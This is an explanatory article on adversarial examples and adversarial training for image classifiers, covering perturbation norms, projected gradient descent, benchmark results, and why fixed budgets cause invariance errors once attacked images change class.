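# Adversarial attacks that exceed the perturbation budget when they need not be imperceptible

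## Adversarial examples, norms and adversarial training

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input designed to make the classifier return a wrong label. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the network during training and teaches it the right labels for the altered inputs. These attacks keep each alteration within a fixed size, called the perturbation budget and usually written ε (epsilon), and the benchmarks used to score the finished network use the same limit. A real attacker who only wants a different label, and does not care whether the alteration shows, can exceed that limit.

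### Two definitions

The term "adversarial example" has a broad meaning, the one just given, and a narrow one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts the broad meaning and stresses that what matters is who supplied the input, not any special property of the input, which need not resemble any other. In the narrow meaning, an adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets right plus a small change that flips the label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines the term this way, with small but deliberately worst-case changes applied to examples from a dataset.

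The narrow meaning became standard because of one finding. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, expected a good image classifier to tolerate tiny changes, since a tiny change cannot turn a picture of a car into a picture of something else. To test this they took an image x, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f answer l:

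$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps each of them between black (0) and white (1). Finding an exact solution is too hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they used an approximate search, which worked for every image they tried on every network they studied. They made changes that a person can hardly see to a column of assorted photographs, and AlexNet, at the time a leading image network, labeled them all "ostrich".

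Random noise lowers a classifier's accuracy far less than changes designed to fool it. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Designed changes with about a sixteenth of the spread reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the images altered this way also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

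The result was puzzling because the changes were so small that the two pictures looked the same to a person, which left no dispute about the right label. Gilmer and colleagues trace the field's later focus on small changes to this result, but they object to that focus as a model of security. Ian Goodfellow is an author of all three papers, so the criticism comes partly from within the same line of research. Gilmer and colleagues also note that by 2018 the changes in newer papers were usually large enough to see. The field had kept the size limit, even though the original reason for it was that the changes were invisible.

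### How to measure a change

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, and so is the difference between two images. A norm turns that second list into a single size. Suppose an attacker alters four pixel values, each on the usual scale from 0 to 255, by (3, 0, −4, 0). The four norms in common use give four different sizes:

- ℓ0 counts the values that changed: 2. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the name has stuck.)
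- ℓ1 adds up the amounts, ignoring signs: 3 + 4 = 7.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single amount: 4.

An attack is norm-bounded if the modified input must stay within distance ε of the starting input. The set of all inputs within that distance is called a ball, whatever its shape; for ℓ∞ it is a cube centred on the starting input.

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ as the most common budget for this dataset. The attacker may change all 3,072 numbers at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps in either direction, or about 3% of its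 range. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the largest possible ℓ2 distance from the original image is therefore √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Two images of random noise are about 22.6 apart on the same scale.

The norm determines which changes the budget permits. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes its three colour values by 1 each, so the ℓ2 distance is √3, about 1.73. That is about the same ℓ2 size as the faint change spread over the whole image, but in ℓ∞ it is about 32 times the budget. A value of ε therefore has to be reported with its norm. Researchers also test CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

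### The objective of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the network settings θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y of input x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

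The inner maximization is the attack. For each training pair (x, y) from the data distribution D, the attacker chooses the change δ that maximizes the loss, from a set S of permitted changes. With the usual budget, S contains every δ whose ℓ∞ norm is at most ε. The outer minimization is the training, in which the developer adjusts θ to make the average of these maximum losses as small as possible.

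If the loss is small for every δ in S, no permitted attack can succeed, whichever method the attacker uses. This is a stronger aim than resisting a list of known attacks, but it covers only perturbations in S. S needs a bound largely because the formula uses the same label y for every δ, which is reasonable only while δ is too small to change what the image shows. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture which images look alike to a person. They used the ℓ∞ ball, which others had already studied, as a natural stand-in and left better notions of similarity to future work.

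### Projected gradient descent

No formula gives the worst δ for a neural network, so the developer has to search for it. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), and it goes like this:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel value, it gives the direction in which a nudge would raise the loss, and how steeply. (Training uses gradients too, but there the network's settings move and the image stays put. Here it is the other way round.)
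3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the ball: if a value has drifted more than ε from where it stood in x, set it back to the limit. Do the same for any value that has left the range a pixel can have.
5. Go back to the gradient and repeat.

As a single formula, with Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

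Follow one pixel value that stands at 120 in the original image. With ε = 8 it may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Say the random start puts it at 123, the step size is 2, and the gradient keeps pointing up. It goes to 125, then 127, then 129, and the projection returns it to 128. There it stays unless the gradient changes sign. (The name says "descent" although the loss is going up, because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

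The fast gradient sign method needs less computation and uses the whole budget in one step: x + ε · sgn(∇L). Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a crude attack can work because networks behave in a largely linear way. Small changes add up in a linear system, so moving each of 3,072 values by 3% in the direction that increases the loss can have a large combined effect, even if each change matters little by itself.

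One-step attacks are not enough for training at larger budgets. Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained only on one-step attacks learned to handle the narrow set of images those attacks produce, but had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD worked better. For CIFAR-10, they used 7 PGD steps of size 2 with ε = 8.

There is good evidence, but no proof, that PGD comes close to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in different places, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated worse points might exist. The outer half of the problem, training the network, also lacks a full proof. Danskin's theorem implies that training on the worst-case input moves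 the network in the right direction, but it assumes an exact worst case and a smoother function than a real network computes. The worst-case loss still went down in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

Adversarial training with a 10-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per round as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It also requires a large network. Some of the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way predicted the same class for every input.

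### What the attacker wants and knows

A size limit is only one part of a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs one particular wrong label, as with the ostriches, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. PGD as described above is untargeted. To make it targeted, the attacker lowers the loss for the target label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

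A network's measured robustness also depends on what the attacker knows, so a robustness figure is ambiguous without that information. A white-box attacker has the network's internals and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has no such access, but may be able to submit inputs and see the labels, or to train a separate network, make adversarial examples on it, and try them on the target. Mądry and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. A 20-step white-box attack reduced accuracy to 45.8%. PGD examples made on an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and examples made on a version without adversarial training reduced it only to 86.0%.

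### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the current standings

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which it gives the correct label everywhere in the ball around the image. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 possible settings, so a single ball can hold 17^3,072 images, too many to check one by one. Researchers instead run strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on some of those images.

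The main public record is RobustBench, a leaderboard that scores every entry with AutoAttack, an automated set of white-box and black-box attacks. In the founding paper, *RobustBench*, its creators also invited outsiders to submit attacks tailored to particular defences, and the leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has reached. Its CIFAR-10 standings at 8/255 in April 2026 included these entries:

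| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues (ranked first) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (ranked second) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Attacks inside the ball fool the undefended network on every test image, so adversarial training helps a great deal there. MeanSparse adds an operation to the trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues. It scores higher than the original network under AutoAttack but slightly lower after a further attack, so it ranks second.

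Progress has been slow. The leading entry dates from 2024 and needed 300 million synthetic training images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 98 robust networks on the same leaderboard and found none newer than 2024. Their clean accuracy averaged 87.49% and their robust accuracy 53.44%, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.50% clean accuracy. Part of the gap in clean accuracy comes from older or weaker network designs, but the defence itself also lowers accuracy on images that nobody has attacked. For the 41 networks where Bunzel could find an ordinary version of exactly the same design, the robust version's clean accuracy was still 7.9 percentage points lower on average.

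Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that scale will close the remaining gap. They trained networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes, fitted curves to the results, and projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Matching human accuracy with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. From a small study of images that had fooled the top network, they estimated that human accuracy under attack is also around 90%. They attribute the human errors to the test, because even at a budget of 8/255, roughly one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label.

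## Why adversarial training limits the size of the change

Adversarial training needs a size limit mainly because every attacked image keeps the label of the image where the attack started. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Every attacked image needs a correct label. Training raises the probability of whatever label the developer supplies, so a wrong label teaches a mistake.
2. No human can supply these labels during training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, trained for 110 passes through them, which produces about 5.5 million attacked images. Labelling them in advance is impossible too, because each one depends on the network's settings at the moment of the attack.
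3. An image that is close enough to a labelled one shows the same thing, so it can take the same label.
4. The attack therefore has to stay close, and ε says how close.

Gilmer and colleagues call the third step label propagation. They were discussing testing, where a researcher can score the network's answers automatically inside the ball, but nobody has an easy way to tell which answers are right outside it. Adversarial training also depends on label propagation.

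The correct label of an altered image is its oracle label, the label a person would give it. The third step assumes that every image in the ball has the same oracle label. The estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that this is not quite true even at 8/255, and the assumption becomes less likely to hold as ε grows.

Other constraints besides a small distance can also guarantee that a change preserves the label. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves its label alone, yet for most images this is a large change in every norm, as Gilmer and colleagues note. A developer can safely train on such shifts because their effect is known beforehand. PGD may alter every pixel value independently, and nobody knows beforehand what the result will show, so training on its output relies on the size limit to keep the label correct.

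### Labels, visibility and fair comparison

Researchers also use ε as a proxy for what people can see and to make results comparable between papers. Both uses are easy to confuse with label propagation.

ε is a poor measure of visibility. Gilmer and colleagues point to sets of images that all lie at the same ℓ2 distance from an original, some nearly identical to it and others plainly different. Studies also disagree on whether the usual budget is visible. Addepalli and colleagues treat 8/255 as imperceptible on CIFAR-10, but allow only 4/255 on a dataset of photographed house numbers, where many images have low contrast. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that changes to ballot images were imperceptible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers recognized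 altered images more than 80% of the time at 8/255, and most of the time at 4/255. These findings do not determine how large ε may be in training, because a person can notice that a picture of a frog has been altered and still recognize the frog.

Researchers almost always use the same value of ε because it serves as a rule for comparison. *PRBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, trains with 8/255 on every dataset except MNIST, from house numbers to a 50-class subset of ImageNet. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) lists 8/255 among settings chosen to match previous work. If researchers set ε at the point where the oracle label starts to change, it would vary between datasets. A shared value has practical benefits, and Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow and colleagues originally meant the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. But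 the convention is not evidence that labels become unreliable at 9/255.

### What happens when the balls overlap

Suppose each input is a single number and there are two training examples, 0 in class A and 1 in class B. With ε = 0.4, the attacker can move the first example anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4 and the second anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4. A classifier that labels inputs below 0.5 as A and inputs above 0.5 as B is correct on every input the attacker can produce.

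With ε = 0.6 the two ranges become −0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 1.6, which overlap between 0.4 and 0.6. The attacker can now reach 0.5 from either example. Training labels that point A in one case and B in the other, but a classifier has to give one answer for it, so it fails on at least one of the two examples. Its robust accuracy cannot exceed 50%, regardless of the network's size or how long it trains. If the network gives class A a probability of p at 0.5, the usual loss is −log p for the class A example and −log(1 − p) for the class B example. The average is lowest at p = ½, where the network favours neither class.

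The conflict begins when ε reaches half the distance between the two training examples. Neither range contains the other example until ε = 1.

MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so at ε = 0.5 the attacker can set every pixel to 0.5 and turn every digit into the same grey square. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, point out that no classifier should then do better than random guessing. They could still train networks at such budgets, but since the attacker can always produce the grey square, a low training loss at ε = 0.5 can only mean that PGD failed to find the worst case. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves a more general result for inputs in which one part indicates the class and the rest is noise. With two equally common classes, if the budget is large enough to erase the informative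 part, the robust error is at least 25% for any network settings.

PGD tries to maximize the loss, and which changes raise the loss depends on the network, so it can produce images of another class without searching for them. Addepalli and colleagues explain this with a simple model from earlier work. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y about 90% of the time, and each of d weak features has a mean of only αy, plus noise with standard deviation 1.

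An ordinary classifier can average the weak features, which reduces the noise to 1/√d. It is right more than 99% of the time if α is above 3/√d, which is 0.03 with 10,000 weak features. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2α, or about 0.06 in this example, can reverse the sign of each weak feature's mean and push accuracy below 1%. A person who goes by the strong feature would see almost no difference.

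A robust classifier uses only the strong feature, so it is right about 90% of the time and tampering with the weak features doesn't affect it. To fool it, the attacker has to change the feature that people also rely on, which changes the oracle label too. Real networks are less tidy, but large attacks on adversarially trained ones do tend to produce images that look like another class. As adversarial training succeeds, the labels it trains on therefore become less reliable. Addepalli and colleagues show a frog that looks partly like a deer after a perturbation of 16/255, but that standard adversarial training still labels "frog".

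### Training with twice the usual budget

Addepalli and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, using four methods. PGD training is the standard one. TRADES trains on the labels of clean images and penalizes differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked versions of an image. AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training, and FAT stops some attacks early. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows results under GAMA, a strong white-box attack.

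| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (AutoAttack) | Robust accuracy at 16/255 (GAMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 |
| PGD training | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 |
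| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36 | 48.14 | 15.18 |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27 | 47.34 | 22.93 |

Training with the larger budget reduced clean accuracy by 5 to 16 percentage points, and all four methods also did worse at the standard test of 8/255. PGD training and FAT gained robustness at 16/255, so training on larger changes can improve robustness to them, though the losses elsewhere were large. TRADES and AWP became less robust even against attacks of the size they had trained on.

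Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the conflicting labels, which is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation for TRADES. Like the training, the test at 16/255 counts the starting image's label as correct, even for frogs that have half turned into deer. A network that had fully learned the training rule and applied it to new images would score well on this test, even where the rule is wrong. TRADES scored worse, so something else went wrong in training.

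### Difficulty in finding good network settings

Shaeiri and colleagues found one likely cause. On MNIST, adversarial training from random starting weights could not reduce the training loss much once the budget ε exceeded about 0.35, and they saw the same failure on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. Changing the network design, optimizer, learning rate or attack settings had little effect.

A better starting point did help. They took a network already adversarially trained at a normal budget and trained it for just five more passes at the larger one. Starting from an undefended network did not work. To see why, they measured the loss along a straight line between the starting weights and the final ones. From a random start at a large ε, the curve was no longer convex, so a method that only moves downhill could get stuck. From the adversarially trained start, it was close to convex. A single line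 through millions of dimensions is weak evidence about the whole landscape, but it is consistent with the training results.

On MNIST, the remedy raised robust accuracy at ε = 0.4 from 15% to 90%, and clean accuracy stayed at 98%. The two-point example suggests why. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. After a change of 0.4, white strokes are still at about 0.6 or above and the black background is at about 0.4 or below, so the digit is still visible and its label is still correct.

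CIFAR-10 photographs rarely have that much contrast, and the same method reduced clean accuracy more. Robust accuracy at 16/255 rose from 18% to 32%, but clean accuracy fell from 87% to 75%. Training up to 32/255 gave 33% clean accuracy and 16% robust accuracy at that budget, compared with 10% for guessing. Addepalli and colleagues later ran the method with a smaller network and a stronger attack, and got 72.0% clean accuracy and 23.0% robust accuracy at 16/255. A good starting point therefore solves part of the problem, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 still falls substantially.

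### Oracle-aligned adversarial training

Addepalli and colleagues proposed a method that deals with the labels as well. Ideally, the network would keep its answer when a person would still see the original class, change its answer when a person would see another class, and be free to answer anything when the image has no clear class. Nobody can sort millions of images this way during training, so the method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, builds two kinds of attack that should fall on the right side by construction. For CIFAR-10 it works like this:

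1. Training starts with a budget of 4/255 and stays there for the first quarter of the run. The budget then rises steadily and reaches 16/255 at the end.
2. Up to 12/255, the method trains in much the same way as TRADES with AWP. The network learns to give an attacked image the same output as the clean one.
3. Above 12/255, the method alternates between two kinds of training step. In one, it runs PGD out to 24/255, far enough for the image to start looking like another class. It then scales the change back to the current budget and trains on the result. The target is a blend of two of the network's own outputs:

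$$\alpha\, f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, f(x+\hat{\delta})$$

Here f(x) is the output for the clean image, δ̂ is the larger change, and α falls from 1 to 0.8. If the network gives 100% probability to frog for the clean image and to deer for the 24/255 version, the final target is 80% frog and 20% deer. In the other kind of step, the attack has to raise the loss while keeping the image similar to the original, so it maximizes the loss minus λ times LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference that compares a network's internal responses to two images. The target is the output for the clean image, and λ rises from 0 to 1.

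Earlier researchers calculated LPIPS with an undefended network, but that version could not distinguish changes that alter the class from changes that do not. An adversarially trained network could distinguish them, so the method calculates LPIPS with a running average of the network it is training.

On an 18-layer network, the method reached 80.24% clean accuracy and 50.88% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 80.47% and 49.87% for AWP trained at 8/255. Under GAMA at 16/255, it scored 22.73% and AWP scored 19.66%. The gain at 8/255 was larger on a bigger network, where robust accuracy was 58.04% compared with 56.17% for AWP, and clean accuracy was almost identical. Training took no longer than with AWP. Training on attacks of 16/255 can therefore improve robust accuracy at the standard budget with little loss of clean accuracy.

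Addepalli and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version (robust accuracy under GAMA) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 throughout, no blended target, no LPIPS | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% |
| Rising budget, no blended target, no LPIPS | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% |
| Full method | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% |

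Increasing the budget during training recovered 5.5 points of clean accuracy, and the blended target and LPIPS together recovered another 3.1. So more of the improvement came from making training easier than from correcting the labels.

The full method is also the least robust of the three at 16/255. This might be intended if the additional failures are images that really have changed class, but nobody can tell without human labels for those images. Addepalli and colleagues prefer to test at 16/255 with attacks that use no gradients, because those tend not to change the oracle label, but such attacks are also weaker, which raises the scores. The blended target also depends on the network's own predictions. If the network misclassifies a clear frog as a deer at 24/255, training reinforces the error, although the 80% weight on the clean output limits the effect.

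### Larger and per-image budgets in recent work

Newer training methods still lose clean accuracy as the budget grows. *SORA* (2026) introduces a form of adversarial training that uses single-step attacks and needs less compute. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy falls from 87.9% at a training budget of 4/255 to 79.9% at 8/255, 72.2% at 12/255 and 67.7% at 16/255. Single-step methods also risk catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist only the training attack. In the same comparison, a competing method called MultiGrad kept 74.9% clean accuracy at 16/255 but had 0% accuracy against a 10-step PGD attack. On biomedical images, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds slightly lower test performance when the training budget rises from 4/255 to 8/255, because the network can rely on fewer features.

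An alternative is to give each image its own budget. Addepalli and colleagues noticed that low-contrast images change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, so a single ε is too large for some images and needlessly small for others. Recent methods vary the budget, but they base it on how the network handles an image rather than on when a person would change the label.

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the images in each training batch by how confident the network was in the right label. Raising the budget to 16/255 caused catastrophic overfitting when applied to the lowest-confidence group, but not when applied to the highest-confidence group. Lowering the budget to 4/255 for the lowest-confidence group improved clean accuracy by about one point and robust accuracy by about half a point. The method therefore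 uses budgets from 4/255 for the lowest-confidence images to 12/255 for the highest-confidence ones. With the default settings, most of a batch of 128 stays near 8/255, and only about eight images at each end get a clearly different budget.

The full method, which also adjusts the training labels, scored 60.44% against 10-step PGD, four points above the best earlier single-step method in the paper's comparison. Most of this apparent gain in robustness disappeared under the stronger AutoAttack, where the method scored 48.08%, below two of the earlier single-step methods. Removing the varying budgets lowered clean accuracy slightly, from 82.67% to 81.70%.

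Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied images that the network classifies correctly but can be made to misclassify with a change of less than 0.8/255. Cutting the training budget for these images to 0.8/255, and then to zero, barely changed the network's final robustness, while the same cuts for all the other images severely damaged it. Their method uses a reduced budget for the fragile images and adds a term that smooths the network's responses. Compared with PGD training on an 18-layer network, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%.

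Both methods improve the trade-off at the usual test budget, but they do not extend label propagation to larger changes, because a network's confidence is a poor guide to how much an image can change before a person would call it something else. An image of a frog that the network classifies with low confidence gets a small budget, even if a person would still recognize the frog after a change several times as large.

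## Why no single distance separates harmless changes from meaningful ones

To set a safe budget for an image, a developer would need to know how far the image can move before a person gives it a different label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this distance ε*(x):

$$\varepsilon^*(x) := \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

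Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change Δ that turns an image x with label y into an image of another class. The oracle O returns the label a person would give x + Δ, or ⊥ if the image fits no class. Turning a frog into a deer therefore counts as a change of class, but scrambling it into static does not. Once ε exceeds ε*(x), the ball of radius ε around x contains an image of another class, and label propagation wrongly gives that image the label y.

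A classifier makes a sensitivity error near x when a perturbation changes its answer but not the oracle label, and an invariance error when a perturbation changes the oracle label but not its answer. Robust accuracy counts every change of answer inside the ball as a mistake, so it cannot detect invariance errors. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every input. No attack can change its answer, but it misclassifies every image that belongs to another class.

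### The dilemma for a fixed radius

With an ideal distance, every image that shares a label with x would be closer to x than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues call such a distance aligned with the oracle, and any other distance misaligned. If the distance is misaligned, then for some image x the nearest image of another class, x₂, is closer than some image x₁ that has the same label as x. The developer still has to choose ε:

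- If ε is below ε*(x), the ball excludes x₂, but it also excludes x₁. Training gives no protection at x₁, so the network may make a sensitivity error there.
- If ε is above ε*(x), the ball includes x₂. A network that resists every attack in the ball must give x₂ the label of x, which is an invariance error.

Suppose an input is a pair of numbers, and its class depends only on whether the second number is positive. The input (0, 0.3) changes class if the second number falls by 0.3, while adding 5 to the first number is harmless. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 around this input contains no input of the other class, but it doesn't include the harmless change. A ball of radius 5 includes it, but also contains (0, −1), which belongs to the other class.

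Moving a photograph sideways by a single pixel is usually a large change in every norm. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured the effect of small shifts and rotations on two 32 × 32 photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse. Both animals were still easy to recognize, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83, and the largest single change was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 28 times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

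Two changes of the same size can also differ in whether they change what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size was imperceptible. If the photograph has 224 × 224 pixels, such noise changes each colour value by about 5% of its range, whereas the pineapple concentrates the change in one place. A network that ignored every ℓ2 change of 19 would have to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. For ℓ∞, Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern of size 16/255 that can make a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class.

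Sharif and colleagues tested this on 399 people recruited online. One group labelled unaltered images, another labelled images altered to fool only a network, and a third labelled images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. A researcher made the third group's MNIST images in a photo editor. For CIFAR-10, the attack raised or lowered SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity between images, while keeping the norm fixed.

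| Dataset and size of change | Human accuracy, unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4–5% of pixels (ℓ0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The norm alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a person will still see the original class. The CIFAR-10 changes were large, though. The ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is more than three times the limit of 8/255, and the ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times the limit of 0.5. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people. They also suggest a separate limit for each image, but know of no automatic way to set it.

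### Invariance errors on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariance errors on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks already resisted fairly large changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for a nearby digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and resizing. For the ℓ∞ attack, it changed the value of each pixel in the test digit by up to ε toward the matching pixel in the other digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limits.

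Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave it the same new label.

| Size of change | Made by | Share given a new label |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 of 784 pixels (ℓ0) | Program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.4 | Program | 37% |
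| ℓ∞ distance of 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

All the judges gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits. The program was much worse than a person at finding changes of size 0.4 that altered the label, so its 37% is a poor estimate of how many labels an attacker could change. Even at 0.3, the budget Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST, more than a fifth of the digits changed class.

A change of 0.4 can alter which digit people see, even though the white strokes stay lighter than the black background. A program that turned every pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5 would recover the original digit, but people do not read digits this way. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that look very different to a person but become identical after thresholding. One network that Tramèr and colleagues trained at 0.4 had a robust accuracy of 90% at that distance. That figure measures how often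 the network kept the original label under attack, even where people would label the altered digit differently.

The same problem affects certified networks, which come with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter their answers on a given share of test images. One such network had a certified robust accuracy of 87% at a distance of 0.4. It agreed with people on only 12% of the 50 handmade digits at that distance. On the 100 automated ones, it agreed with people 63% of the time according to the results section of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues, although the introduction gives 60%. A network that always kept the original label would score about the same, since people gave a different label to 88% of the handmade digits and 37% of the automated ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees an unchanged answer even for some changes that should alter it.

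Adversarial training made these errors more common. When people gave a new label to a digit that had been altered automatically at 0.3, an undefended network gave the same label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. These percentages come from a small set of images, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found more invariance errors at larger budgets. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

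Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST contains few images like the altered ones. Its digits are centred, upright and almost black and white, so a network can score well with features that people would not use. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well, and changes of 0.4 barely affect that count. Tramèr and colleagues tried to discourage such shortcuts by rotating and shifting the digits during training. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained on large ℓ∞ changes still did worse than an undefended network.

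Excessive invariance also occurs without adversarial training. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) uses large, visible changes that make an image unrecognizable while the network keeps its original, correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a separate recognition network, used as a stand-in for people, fell to about 49%, while the attacked network stayed at 100%. A pilot with five people also found a gap between human and network accuracy. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful. Most of these images lose their class instead of gaining a new one, so they are not invariance errors under the definition used by Tramèr and colleagues. They still show that a network's confidence in a label does not mean a person can still see the object.

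### Why a perfect distance is as hard as a perfect classifier

A perfectly aligned distance would avoid the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

An aligned distance for CIFAR-10 would give us a perfect classifier. The classifier would need only one labelled example from each of the ten classes, and would give any new image the label of the nearest example. If the new image shows a frog, alignment guarantees that the frog example is closer to it than the other nine, so the label is correct. The same reasoning works for every class.

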